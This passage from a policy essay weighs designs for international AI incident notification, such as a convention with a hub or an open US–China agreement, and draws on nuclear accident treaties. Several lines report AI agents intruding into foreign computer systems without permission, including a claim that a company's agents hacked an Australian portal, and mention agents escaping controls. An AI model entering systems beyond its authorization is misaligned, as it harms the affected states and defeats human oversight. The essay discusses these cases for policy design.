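A convention would suit Australia's problem best. As in the 1986 Convention, the duty to notify could depend on effects across a border, whether or not there was a risk of war. For example, a state might have to give notice when it learns that an AI system run from its territory has entered or damaged important computers in another state without permission. Drafters would have to define "important", but they could do much of this by listing the sectors covered, such as health, energy and finance.

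The 1986 Convention made reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and governments would probably want to exempt military and intelligence AI from mandatory reporting too. An AI convention could then require reports of accidents involving an AI agent in a hospital but not in a missile warning system, where a rival would most need an explanation.

Secrets would be harder to handle among many states than between two. A company that has just discovered a weakness will not want ten governments to read the details, and a government may not want its rivals to know which of its agencies suffered a breach. The hub could send the full notice only to the affected states and give the others a short warning that describes the technical fault without naming anyone. Members would have to trust the hub's staff with the full version.

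A convention can be open-ended, but it needs a way to update its definitions, because a list of dangerous systems written in 2027 could be out of date by 2029. An expert committee could revise the list of sectors and the reporting form without a new treaty, just as British and Soviet agencies could revise their hotline arrangements. Governments would want to keep control of the basic duty to notify.

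The hub's main strength is routine practice, since a single exercise can test every member at once. The IAEA already runs regular exercises for nuclear emergencies. Members could also send the hub a yearly statement saying whether they had had a reportable incident, as the last section suggested for India and Pakistan.

Choosing the hub would be difficult. The OECD and the network of safety institutes have relevant experience, but China belongs to neither. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but the United States would probably not report its companies' failures to a body that China had founded. A United Nations body would have wider membership, but no UN agency has the inspectors and long experience in AI that the IAEA has in nuclear safety.

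A hub also adds a step, and the delay matters when a rival suspects an attack. In a crisis over a power grid, US officials would still want to speak to Chinese officials directly. An extra hour would hardly have mattered for a notice like Australia's, which came after 84 days.

### A US–China text that others can join

An AI incident agreement open to other states would reverse the choice the United States made in 1971, when it kept its nuclear accident agreement with the Soviet Union bilateral. All parties would have the same trigger for notification from the start, and third countries would not have to negotiate their own agreements. Britain or France could join within months if they accepted terms they had not helped to write.

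The United States and China do not yet have an AI incident notification agreement that other states could join. The September statements fill a few lines in two separate documents, and the two governments would first have to write an agreement and then decide to open it. One of the American objections of 1972 would also apply again, because the agreement would have to specify whether a new member such as Australia owed notice to both powers, to every member or only to states that an incident affected. If eight states joined and all ten members notified each other directly, they would need 45 links. If the eight new members exchanged notices only with Washington and Beijing, the ten would need 17.

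Washington might also dislike having the same duties towards Australia as towards China, because it could want to tell an ally much more. The text can set a minimum and leave any two parties free to share more by separate arrangement.

States would also argue over who may join. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and would have good reasons to want warnings, but Beijing would refuse to let it join as a state. If each founder could veto new members, one could, for political reasons, keep out the places that most needed to be informed.

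The confidentiality rules would reflect what the United States and China could accept from each other, so notices would probably be brief. Brief notices would suit a government that mainly wants reassurance better than they would suit Australia. A fixed term would be risky for states that joined later, because Washington and Beijing could end everyone's rights by not renewing their own agreement. The drafters could avoid this by keeping the text in force among the remaining parties.

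Exercises might be the easiest part to open to other states. The two governments could invite observers to a yearly test before allowing anyone to join the agreement, so that other states could learn the procedures and see whether the channel works. Even if they kept the agreement closed, they could publish the notice form, which would give other states a model, as the French letters did for Britain.

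Separate agreements suit rivals that fear an attack, while a hub suits states that need to repair damage. An open text could cover some of both, but only if the United States and China first agree on what triggers a notification. They have shown little public sign of doing so.

### Objections

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but private companies hold most of the facts about AI incidents. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore doubted that the channel would be used effectively, and The Straits Times noted that it did not involve the private sector. The objection is sound, so domestic reporting has to come first or at least at the same time. The laws in Europe and California show that governments can require it. Companies should also warn the victim without waiting for diplomats, since that would have been the fastest way to tell Australia. The notice between governments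 would follow and state that the government did not order the intrusion, an assurance that a company cannot credibly give.

AI incidents also happen far more often than nuclear accidents, so a channel that covers many kinds of incident could produce too many notices. If ten states each sent one a week through a hub that forwarded everything, each state would receive nine a week, or about 470 a year. Officials would soon stop reading them carefully. A channel could reserve its urgent line for incidents that look like an attack or are still doing harm, and collect the rest in a monthly report.

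Frequent incidents would also have an advantage, because staff who handle real notices every month are more likely to send an embarrassing one promptly. They would also make silence easier to interpret than it is in the nuclear case. If qualifying incidents happened at random about six times a year, the chance of none in a given year would be e^(−6), or roughly one in 400. A government that received no notices all year could therefore be fairly sure that its partner was not reporting.

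Notices can also reveal weaknesses, since a rival can learn which controls failed from a description of how an agent escaped them. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A first message needs very little sensitive information. It could give the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still active and whether the state intended the action. Officials could agree on the wording in advance, as Washington and Moscow did with their "ATOM" messages.

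Companies have sometimes gone further in public. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including the Australian portal. But a government will be reluctant to report an intrusion that the other side has not noticed, however the agreement is worded. As with nuclear notices, the receiving state would also have to check the message against its own evidence, because a state could attack on purpose and blame a runaway agent.

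The last objection is that the nuclear sample is tiny. Four agreements and no published notices cannot show that accident agreements prevent wars, and it would be wrong to promise that AI agreements will. The agreements are better evidence about drafting, because readers can see what the texts leave out without waiting for an accident. The silence after the BrahMos launch is a single case, but it shows that two governments can have working hotlines and still not call. That is a reason to test the AI incident channel with minor incidents first.
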